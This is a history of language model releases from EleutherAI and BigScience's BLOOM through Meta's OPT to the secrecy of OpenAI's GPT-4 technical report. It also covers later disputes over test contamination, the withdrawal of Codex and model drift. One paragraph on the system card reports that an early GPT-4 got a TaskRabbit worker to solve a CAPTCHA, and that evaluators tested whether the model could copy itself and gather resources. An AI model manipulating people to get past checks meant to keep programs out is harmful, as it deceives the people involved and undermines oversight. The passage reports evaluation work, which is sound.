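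Leahy left in early 2022 to found Conjecture, a British company working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI explained that volunteers would not do boring work without pay. It also joked that Leahy wanted employees whom he could legally stop from sharing "infohazards", or information that is dangerous to spread, which fits his view of the GPT-3 paper. He still joined EleutherAI's board when it became a non-profit institute in 2023. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast episode *When hackers take on AI*, he talked about the importance of opening AI to people who can do valuable research on it.

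### What became of EleutherAI

After GPT-NeoX-20B, the group almost fell apart. Its most experienced members were doing unpaid work that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, and several left for Conjecture, OpenAI or the image-generation company Stability AI. By late 2022, other groups had released five models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B that anyone could download, so EleutherAI could return to the research it had wanted large models for. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a set of models in many sizes with copies saved throughout training, designed for studying how models learn. Two papers cited it within a week.

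EleutherAI says its institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff. In June 2025 it announced the Common Pile, a collection of only openly licensed text, and a coalition to improve how researchers test models. It also started a mentored summer research programme and published a retrospective on it in May 2026. Its researchers are now trying to build safeguards into open models that still work after someone has downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them. In 2021 the group had called attempts to keep such models from bad actors futile. It still publishes models, but it now treats what people do with them as a problem that their makers might partly solve.

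### BigScience and the French supercomputer

BigScience began in late 2020, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which had held back its own version of GPT-2 in 2019, started talking to the people who run Jean Zay about spare capacity on the machine, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. They soon settled on building a language model of roughly GPT-3's size. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who helped to organise the project, recall in *BigScience* that they were bothered by companies training such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people most likely to be hurt.

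BigScience ran for about a year and a half from January 2021. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, including lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists, and hundreds of them contributed directly. Contributors included Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who had published a copy of GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model, and Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2's release.

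BigScience's participants worked in 30 groups, on subjects from engineering to law. Each group's chairs were responsible for telling the other groups about decisions that affected them. Groups were meant to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. Most discussion took place in writing because no meeting time suited members on every continent. The members also wrote an ethical charter based on openness, inclusion and responsibility. Discussions became emotional, and few people joined in until there was a first draft to respond to. They adopted the final version by questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but included people who had no time for the debate.

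Akiki and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call the "train first, ask questions later" approach, but they only partly succeeded. Ideally, the data governance group would have settled its rules before anyone looked for text, and others would have analysed the text before training started. But the project could use the supercomputer only at certain times, so the groups had to do much of this work at once. OpenAI's critics in 2019 had wanted a lab to consult widely before it decided anything. BigScience consulted about as widely as anyone could, but it still had to work to the training schedule.

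### Choosing the text

For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) object in *BLOOM*, the paper on BigScience's finished model, that this method favours an American view of the world. BigScience wanted people who knew each language to choose its texts.

BigScience's organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, they added a group of African languages related to Swahili, and other languages of India alongside Hindi and Urdu. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they chose its sources and helped decide how to clean them. Volunteers found 252 sources at events organised with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers set the filters that removed spam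 in each language.

The resulting collection, ROOTS, had 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The project needed more text than its hand-picked sources provided to make full use of its computing time, so 38% came from a general crawl of the web. It asked some owners for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. It could publish only 223 of the 498 parts because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the owners, but researchers could apply for access to the rest.

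Adding a language to the training data did not guarantee that the model could use it, and careful governance did not make up for a lack of text. Twenty-two of the 46 languages were from sub-Saharan Africa, but together they made up about 0.4 gigabytes, or one four-thousandth of the collection, while English made up 30%. Le Scao and colleagues tested translation with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The model scored 45 from English into French, 2.6 from English into Yoruba, and 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba.

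The engineers trained the model on 384 processors for three and a half months, and BigScience released it as BLOOM in July 2022. It had 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3, and anyone could download them. This open counterpart came just over two years after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, compared with about six months for GPT-2. Withholding the model had therefore delayed others much longer the second time, at least those without a large company or a national supercomputer behind them.

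### A licence that forbids some uses

BigScience's lawyers and ethicists wrote a Responsible AI Licence for BLOOM. The model is free, but users must accept 13 restrictions on how they use it. BigScience based these on its ethical charter and a document on what BLOOM was and was not suitable for. The restrictions also cover models derived from BLOOM, whether by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its output. The code has an ordinary open-source licence with no such restrictions.

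People in the open-source software movement object to licences of this kind on principle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source, excludes any licence that bars people from using the work in a particular field. BLOOM's code meets this definition but its weights do not, and Le Scao and colleagues call the model "open-access" instead. The principle also has a practical purpose. Programmers can combine open-source software from thousands of authors because they don't have to check each author's list of disapproved uses, which nobody could keep track of at that scale.

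It is also unclear whether such a licence prevents misuse. BLOOM's restrictions are firmer than the request OpenAI attached to the small GPT-2, because they are conditions of a legal agreement. But BigScience cannot see what people do with the weights or take them back, and the licence is unlikely to deter a propagandist.

The licence is better suited to preventing accidental harm. Hospitals, police forces and large companies take licences seriously. They are also the users most likely to do damage without meaning to, by relying on a model for decisions it cannot make well. BigScience worried about these well-meaning users too, and Le Scao and colleagues mention the dire consequences that inflated expectations could have in medicine. BigScience showed that a group can publish weights and still set rules for their use, but such rules are nearly useless against people unwilling to follow them,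 such as the liars and spammers OpenAI worried about in 2019.

### Meta shares a model with approved researchers

Two months before BLOOM, Meta had released a family of models called OPT on partly open terms. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote in *OPT* that they aimed to match GPT-3's sizes and abilities so that others could study such models. Meta published the weights of the models with up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the weights of the largest, OPT-175B, on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and company labs, under a non-commercial licence.

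Meta was doing on a larger scale what Rowan Zellers had done with Grover in 2019, when he emailed the weights to academics who asked. Meta's researchers thought the technology was "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted people to measure the limits of such models before anyone built products on them. They also hoped to spare other groups from repeating an expensive training run. Meta had no product like GPT-3 to protect, so it gave up less by sharing than OpenAI would have.

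Meta also published the logbook its engineers kept during training, which recorded problems that papers usually leave out. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of broken hardware, and replaced more than 100 machines. Several times the model suddenly began to get worse, and the engineers went back to an earlier copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. Leahy had lacked this sort of knowledge in 2019, when he followed OpenAI's paper closely and still got a bad model.

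The table sets the releases side by side.

| Model | Weights | Released | Who could get the weights | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | March 2021 | Anyone | Public |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | Anyone | Public |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | Anyone | Public |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022 | Approved researchers, for non-commercial use | Described in the paper |
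| BLOOM | 176 billion | July 2022 | Anyone who accepted 13 restrictions | Partly public |

EleutherAI moved quickly because it had nobody to consult, and it released its first models 16 months before BigScience released BLOOM. It was also fragile, because it depended on one company's processors and on people's free time. BigScience had public money and a fixed schedule, and it produced a full-size model with a record of who had chosen the data and why. Biderman and others from EleutherAI joined BigScience in 2022, and the project built on EleutherAI's software for testing models. The two projects differed most on caution. EleutherAI asked whether a model was dangerous at all, decided that it wasn't, and attached no conditions. BigScience assumed that any such model could do harm in the wrong setting.

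### How close they came to GPT-3

On benchmarks, OPT-175B and BLOOM matched the 2020 version of GPT-3 fairly well. Meta's researchers found that OPT did about as well as GPT-3 on ten standard language tests and worse on three, with erratic results on a few more. OPT did somewhat worse than GPT-3 when the prompt included examples. Le Scao and colleagues found that BLOOM generally did worse than OPT on English tests when the prompt had no examples, and as well or better when it had one. On several of these tests, though, most models did hardly better than chance.

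Such comparisons are less exact than they look. Meta's team could not reproduce one of OpenAI's published scores for GPT-3, even by running the test through OpenAI's own interface. EleutherAI found that scores on a well-known multiple-choice exam depended on whether the test checked the model's preference for the right letter or for the right answer written out. The difference was about as large as the gap in scores between a model with 6.7 billion weights and one with 175 billion.

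OPT was more likely than GPT-3 to produce abusive text, and it showed a stronger preference for stereotyped sentences in almost every category that Meta tested, such as age and race. Meta blamed the large amount of unmoderated Reddit conversation in the training text, which it had deliberately left uncorrected because it put reproducing GPT-3 ahead of reducing harmful output. But OPT was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, probably because of the same Reddit data.

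*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), published by Stanford in November 2022, was the best independent comparison. It ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. The open models trailed the best private models on every main task. OPT, BLOOM and the Chinese model GLM had greatly reduced the gap within a year, though the comparison left out some private models that were probably very good.

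The most accurate model was a newer version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Anthropic's model, with only 52 billion weights, was also near the top because it had received similar training. While the open projects spent two years catching up with GPT-3's size, OpenAI had found that this training helped more than size. OPT was bad at following instructions. When given an instruction, it tended to write a conversation that began with that instruction. BigScience did train a version of BLOOM to follow instructions, called BLOOMZ.

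Size was also a poor guide to a model's accuracy. In *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), GPT-NeoX-20B answered 14.5% of the questions correctly and the 13-billion-weight version of OPT answered 10.9%. LLaMA, a newer model from Meta that also had 13 billion weights, answered 38.2%.

### What researchers did with the models

Many researchers cared more about being able to inspect a model than about matching GPT-3. Black and colleagues listed seven pieces of work on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public models had made possible, including a measurement of how much of its training text a model memorises. They also described a study by Razeghi and others that needed both GPT-J and its training text, the Pile. It found that GPT-J was much better at sums that appeared often in that text, which suggests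 that the model partly remembers answers instead of calculating them. Black and colleagues saw no reason why GPT-3 should be different, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released its training text.

Other researchers used the weights to study what happens inside a model as it runs. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) reports an attempt to detect false statements from the activity inside a version of OPT with 6.7 billion weights. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) still used three sizes of OPT in experiments on more efficient training, although newer models gave better answers by then.

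Both used OPT models of 6.7 billion weights or fewer, probably because larger models required too much hardware. Even GPT-NeoX-20B needed a pair of expensive graphics cards to run and much more to fine-tune, and BigScience ran BLOOM on 16 processors. EleutherAI had argued that researchers needed large models because some abilities appear only in them, but a university that could download BLOOM often could not do much with it. Researchers also do not always use what a lab shares. By the time of its second retrospective, EleutherAI had received no serious requests for the copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from different stages of training.

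## The GPT-4 technical report, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT had made language models famous. By then anyone could download BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-4 accepted pictures as well as text and did far better than earlier models on many tests. OpenAI sold access to it and published a 98-page technical report, but left out almost everything an engineer would need to build a similar model.

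### What OpenAI published

Most of the document is about what GPT-4 could do and what harm it might cause. OpenAI had tested the model on exams written for people. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, reports that it scored in the top 10% on a simulated US bar exam. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, writes that it got top marks on many of the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take, but scored poorly on the two in English.

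OpenAI also reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. This matters to engineers because labs can't afford to train a model this large repeatedly to find the best settings. They have to find them on small models and trust that they will still work on the large one.

OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made things up, or hallucinated, knew little about events after September 2021, and did not learn from its conversations. The model had been good at judging how likely its answers were to be right, but it got worse at this after OpenAI fine-tuned it using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought this important when he reviewed the report in *AI #4*.

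A safety report, which OpenAI called a system card, begins on page 41. More than 50 experts had helped OpenAI look for risks. Without safeguards, GPT-4 could advise on planning attacks and give more detailed guidance on illegal activities than earlier models could. OpenAI said that the released version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content, but that the safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, did preliminary tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. An early version persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

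The system card gave a far more thorough account of risk than OpenAI had given for GPT-2, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had dismissed as a list of bullet points. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Hugging Face, wrote one of the sharper criticisms of the release in Interconnects' *GPT4*, but he thought the system card was one of the best things OpenAI had published and a road map for anyone testing their own product. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna said that researchers had invented such cards to show how well a system works for different groups of people, especially marginalised ones. They called OpenAI's version a "facade of documentation" that contained no description of the training data.

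### What it left out

A short passage about the report's scope angered researchers. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was a Transformer, like its earlier models, trained to predict the next piece of text using public data such as web pages and data licensed from other companies, and then refined with RLHF. The report gave no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction, training method, "or similar", a phrase that could cover nearly anything. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models as its reasons.

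OpenAI added that it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them in that passage or say when it would consult them.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024 gave OpenAI credit for GPT-4 on six of 29 questions about what the public could find out about its data, labour, computing and training. Outsiders knew, for example, that the computers belonged to Microsoft and that OpenAI had filtered some erotic text out of the training data. They did not know how much text there was or where it came from, how long the training took, how much energy it used, or what OpenAI's contractors paid the people who rated answers.

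The table compares what OpenAI made available with each of its three disputed models.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and design of the network | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Training text | Described, not released | Described, not released | Public and licensed data, sources not named |
| Weights | Smallest model only, the rest by November | Withheld | Withheld |
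| Public use of the largest model | None until November | Through the API | Paid, through ChatGPT Plus or the API |

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model because it worried that people would misuse it, but it published roughly how it had built GPT-2, and a competent team could make its own. With GPT-4 it kept the method secret and sold access to the model, so a spammer could subscribe for $20 a month. The secrecy did nothing to stop people from misusing the finished model, and OpenAI relied on other measures against them. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Kahn that the company had trained the model to resist abuse, prohibited some uses in its terms and set up monitoring, and that it judged these precautions good enough for a release.

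### "Masquerading as research"

Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at Nomic AI, was among the first to quote the passage. In a Twitter thread on the day of the release, reposted a week later as *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023), he wrote that the report "proudly declares" that OpenAI was disclosing nothing about its training set. He thought people could now stop treating the "Open" in the company's name as meaningful. David Picard, an AI researcher at the École des Ponts ParisTech, asked OpenAI to change its name as soon as possible.

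The next day VentureBeat interviewed William Falcon, who created PyTorch Lightning, a popular set of tools for training neural networks, and ran the company behind it. Falcon said several times that OpenAI had every right to stop rivals from copying its product. But he was annoyed that it had put out a paper of more than 90 pages that looked academic and gave readers no way to check its results. "You're masquerading as research," he said. "That's the problem." He said that if a company merely claimed its product was ten times faster, people would know to be skeptical.

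Several academics made similar criticisms to Vice or on Twitter. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thought it misleading to call the document a technical report when it had no technical details. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, at the Allen Institute for AI, tweeted, "It's a product. Not science." Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Bender was not surprised by the secrecy and accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies" while claiming to work for humanity's benefit. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* that OpenAI and Microsoft were "substituting press releases for science".

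The complaint about presentation is fair. OpenAI used the NeurIPS conference's template, as Schmidt pointed out, and listed itself as the author. Lambert objected to "science-washing" and to the document collecting citations on a public archive when no conference would accept it. OpenAI could have avoided much of this criticism by calling the document a product report. The criticism of its substance would still stand, though, because researchers would have been just as unable to check GPT-4's scores.

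Falcon was less convincing about how open the field had been. He said that Google always wrote papers that others could replicate, even if only four people in the world had the skill to do it. But companies had long kept their datasets private, and nobody published an open model of GPT-3's size until nearly two years after its paper. He was right that readers of the earlier papers at least knew what went into the models. He also said that many of the people complaining on Twitter were OpenAI's competitors, and that they were really upset because they could not copy the model.

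He worried about precedent, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation had in 2019. He expected start-ups with no background in academic research to conclude from OpenAI's example that they did not need to explain anything. Kambhampati also thought research on large models was entering a "proprietary" phase, and found it ironic that a company founded for openness had started it.

Jack Clark had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director, and had since helped found Anthropic, a competitor. He was less interested in the missing science than in OpenAI's power over the model. In *Import AI 321*, a week after the release, he called GPT-4 "hard power politics rendered via computation" because one private company controlled the weights and set the terms on which everyone else used them. He compared the model to an oil refinery in the early days of the oil industry, and expected a similar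 political reaction. He was also sure that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full range of what GPT-4 could do, so nobody knew all the ways to misuse it.

### How Sutskever ranked the two reasons

OpenAI had cited both competition and safety without saying which mattered more. Sutskever ranked them in an interview with James Vincent of The Verge, published on 15 March as *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He called both reasons self-evident. GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. For the moment, he added, safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, though he expected this to change as models became capable of great harm.

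Sutskever told other people the same thing. Kahn reported in Fortune that day that the secrecy was mainly due to competition, and that Sutskever gave safety as a reason for limiting information about more capable models in future. On 26 April, in a talk that Stanford eCorner published as *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models because of worries about powerful AI or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that current models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in a "competitive phase".

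This weakens the charge that Sutskever used safety as a cover for commercial motives, since he freely admitted those motives within a day of the release. The charge fits the technical report better. Anyone who read only the report would have thought that safety was already about as strong a reason as the commercial one, and many more people would quote the report's sentence on its reasons than would read the interviews.

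When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if you believe, as OpenAI does, that AI will one day be unbelievably potent, then open-sourcing it makes no sense. Open-sourcing usually means releasing code and weights, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3, though it had still described the network in detail. His explanation gives a reason to keep future weights private, but it does not explain why OpenAI had stopped disclosing how many weights a model has.

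Sutskever also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI is unwise. Less than two years later, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief executive on the company's secrecy. The prediction had failed by then, even inside OpenAI, though this is little evidence of whether open-sourcing AI is unwise.

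### Who would have gained from the missing details

OpenAI did not explain how publishing a detail such as the number of weights could make anyone less safe. It might help criminals or propagandists do harm, or it might help other labs catch up and so rush everyone into building powerful systems carelessly. These two dangers should be considered separately. One can judge how far the risk of misuse explains the omissions by asking who would have used each omitted fact, and for what.

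The size of the model and the amount of computing would have been very useful to a rival but useless to a spammer, who needs a working model. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing, and labs use them to plan. Clark's newsletter described a recent example in which the company AssemblyAI worked out that a speech model with 300 million weights would need about 625,000 hours of recordings. Competitors could have used GPT-4's size and computing, along with its published scores, to work out how much a model that good costs and whether OpenAI was spending its money efficiently.

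The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it, so other researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 was better because OpenAI had used more computing or because it had found better methods. Competition explains the omission, and fear of lawsuits does not, since publishing a parameter count carries little legal risk.

The energy used in training is roughly the number of chips, times the power each draws, times the hours they run. A rival who knew the energy and the kind of chip could therefore estimate the amount of computing, and outsiders were already guessing that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors. Luccioni wanted the figures to find out how much carbon dioxide the training had released. A carbon estimate could not help anyone write propaganda, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to refuse her. It could still have shown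 the figures to an auditor or published a rough range.

Details of the network's design and training method would have helped rivals most. Outsiders could infer some of them from OpenAI's earlier papers and from the long list of staff who had worked on each part. But a company about to spend a fortune on one training run needs exact settings, and would also like to know which ideas failed. Falcon thought that Anthropic and others had copied OpenAI's earlier results because they knew the methods, and that OpenAI had added something new to GPT-4 that it wanted to keep secret.

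A hostile government with enough money could use these details too, so the safety reason is stronger here than for the other items. But OpenAI described in the system card how it had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. This was arguably the information it had most reason to keep secret on safety grounds, because it might help people get round the refusals. OpenAI was right to publish it, since other labs can use it to make their own models safer, but this means the company's choice of what to withhold followed commercial value more closely than usefulness to an attacker.

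The secrecy about training data hurt researchers most. Schmidt argued that nobody can decide where a model should not be used without knowing what biases it has picked up from its training text. He told Vincent that he would not trust a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. His own work showed that a description of the training data is useful even when a lab keeps the data private. Because OpenAI had explained in 2019 how it chose web pages for GPT-2, the students at Brown could collect a similar set. Schmidt's company had mapped that set the week before GPT-4 came out, and he wrote that it was very easy to find awful material in it. OpenAI published no such description for GPT-4, so nobody could make even an approximate map of its data.

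Timnit Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper had warned about collections of text too large to check, told VentureBeat that the paper was now more relevant than ever. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a similar complaint when OpenAI later published a paper on reducing GPT-4's errors. She said OpenAI had released a small set of human feedback with that paper but still no basic details of the data behind the model.

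The secrecy about data also made the exam results harder to believe. OpenAI admitted that a minority of the exam problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data, though it thought the scores were representative. It may have been right, but outsiders could not search the data for the questions, and Kahn wrote that some experts already suspected the results were less impressive than they looked. Later researchers comparing their own systems with GPT-4 had the same difficulty.

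A description of the data would have helped an attacker very little, but rivals would have wanted it. Lambert noticed that more people had worked on data than on any other part of the project, and Falcon believed that data would eventually matter more than the choice of model. Competition is therefore enough to explain this omission too, but other explanations are plausible.

Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons, because hiding the training data also made it harder for people to sue. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images were then suing companies over image generators, including Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion's training dataset was public, so artists could search it for their pictures, but writers could not search GPT-4's training text for their books.

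Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason for the secrecy. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material. Lawyers often advise companies not to answer such questions, so his silence does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything. But he had not denied that liability was a reason, and secrecy would have helped protect the company from lawsuits whether or not that was the motive.

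The remaining omissions concern the human raters. Luccioni objected that OpenAI had said nothing about the hours they worked. OpenAI did state that it paid market wages and let raters opt out of unpleasant tasks, but it did not give the wages, name the contractors or say which countries the raters lived in. These facts would have been useless to an attacker and of little use to a rival. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI saw no benefit in publishing them and some risk of bad press.

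### The argument from a race

None of the omitted details would have helped an ordinary criminal much. The better safety argument for withholding them is that publication would have helped other labs match GPT-4 sooner. Mowshowitz welcomed the secrecy for this reason. He thought that founding a lab to give everyone powerful AI was "the worst possible thing you could do". He gave OpenAI's staff great credit for admitting that the original vision was a mistake, but complained that they had not fully learned their lesson, because OpenAI was publishing its software for testing models.

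Some of OpenAI's critics had already made a large part of this argument. EleutherAI and Connor Leahy had attributed nearly all the damage from GPT-3 to the published paper. If they were right, OpenAI had withheld the wrong thing by keeping GPT-3's weights private. With GPT-4, it withheld the kind of technical detail that the GPT-3 paper had disclosed. Anyone who fears far more powerful AI has reason to want rivals to spend months rediscovering GPT-4's methods, even if GPT-4 itself is fairly harmless.

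Sutskever told his Stanford audience that sharing weak models is a great thing, but he thought it would be obviously irresponsible to give away a future system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, renting the space, hiring technicians and doing the paperwork. A lab that has always published its methods may find it hard to stop at the right moment, which is an argument for withholding them sooner. A senior member of OpenAI had defended the GPT-2 decision in similar terms. Altman gave a further reason for wanting OpenAI to stay ahead when he told ABC News that other developers would not "put some of the safety limits that we put on", as Fortune reported.

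The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI was doing more than anyone else to speed up the race. ChatGPT had led Google and Microsoft to rush language models into their products, and OpenAI now advertised that a much better model was possible. Lambert thought that others would find GPT-4 far easier to reproduce because they knew it existed. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, tweeted that anyone else with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and that it was "just protecting their place in the market". OpenAI had also told its competitors that large models behave predictably, which makes an enormous training run a safer investment. A lab that mainly wanted to slow the field would have kept quiet about that, and perhaps about GPT-4 itself.

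Rivals could also learn from the product. Clark described how researchers at Stanford had just taken LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked a few weeks earlier, and fine-tuned it on answers from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The answers cost about $500 and the fine-tuning about $100. In blind comparisons, their model, Alpaca, beat the OpenAI model 90 times and lost 89 times. Alpaca imitated an older model on fairly simple requests, and it needed a good model to start from, so nobody could have made a model like GPT-4 this way for $600. But a company that sold access to its model was still giving away some of what it had learned, however little it published.

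The secrecy probably slowed some competitors, though nobody can say by how much. Whether that made the world safer depends on whether OpenAI used its lead to be more careful. Its staff told Kahn that they spent about six months after the main training making GPT-4 safer and easier to use, which is some evidence that it did. But the public had to trust the company on this, and the lead was also worth a great deal of money to OpenAI.

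Jess Whittlestone, who had written about the tension between openness and prudence in 2019, was by then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details, and that she worried about AI advancing faster than society could adapt. But she was also concerned about the concentration of power, and did not think individual companies should make these decisions. She wanted agreed rules under which independent outsiders would examine a model's risks and whether to release it. OpenAI planned to choose the outsiders itself, and they would only advise.

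## Doing research on models whose makers disclose little, 2023 to 2026

Researchers complained about GPT-4's technical report but kept using the model because it was the best language model on sale, and their colleagues and reviewers wanted to know how well it performed. They had to work out what their experiments could show when they did not know what text the model was trained on and OpenAI could change or withdraw it.

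### Whether GPT-4 had already seen the questions

OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 largely through its exam results. An exam score is weak evidence of a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, a problem called test contamination. OpenAI had admitted to some contamination, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried to find out how much there was. They published their results in March 2023 as *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* in AI Snake Oil, their newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI.

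Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that GPT-4 had memorised problems came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Its training data ended in September 2021, so Narayanan and Kapoor gave it problems from different times in that year. It regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and failed every one published after 12 September. When they typed in only the title of an old problem, the model produced a link to the contest in which it had appeared. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

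OpenAI's own Codeforces score was sound, because it came from recent problems, on which GPT-4 had done badly. But most of the other exams it used were public, and outsiders could not sort those questions by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question, then recalculating the score without the questions it found. Narayanan and Kapoor called this superficial, since it could miss a question that had appeared with different names and numbers. They preferred software that compares meanings, though they conceded that there is no objective way to decide how similar is too similar.

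They thought that OpenAI had probably used a fresh exam paper for the bar exam, where GPT-4 had reportedly scored in the top 10%. That result later came into doubt for a different reason. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*, a researcher at MIT found that OpenAI may have been comparing the model with people who had failed the exam at least once. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* urged AI developers to test their models more rigorously and openly. An outsider could find this mistake because it concerned the human candidates, but only OpenAI had the training text needed to check properly for contamination.

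Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that bar exams overemphasise knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, and test little of the rest of a lawyer's job. No amount of disclosure would have resolved this objection.

### Codex is switched off

On a Monday that month, OpenAI announced that it would end access on Thursday to Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to write code. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that Codex had been a free trial for more than a year, but he thought three days' notice would shake people's confidence in OpenAI.

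In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor reported finding 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. The count is rough, since some of these papers may not have depended on the model and others may have used it without naming it in the abstract. Researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that no longer runs. If they try it on a newer model and get a different result, the original paper may have been wrong, or the two models may differ.

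OpenAI responded to the complaints by letting researchers apply to keep using Codex, but it chose whom to approve and offered access only for "a limited period of time" without saying how long. It told everyone else to move to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex at some tasks. For its newer models, OpenAI offered fixed versions called snapshots, but it promised to keep each one available for only three months, and peer review can easily take longer than that.

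A company has ordinary reasons to retire old models, because each one is another target for attackers and another system for engineers to maintain. Those reasons don't justify doing it on three days' notice. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that software companies usually give months or years of warning.

### A study that nobody can repeat

OpenAI also changed models that were still on sale. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test was whether the models could tell if a number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

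In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes. The test had used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. When they looked at composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, and that later fine-tuning had only changed which answer the model gave when guessing.

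Chen and colleagues then revised the study and added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000.

| Correct answers, primes and composites | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The new figures confirmed that the June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. Chen and colleagues had asked the models to think step by step. In March GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June they averaged about four, the length of "[No]". The researchers read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. They thought GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which would explain several of the other changes they saw.

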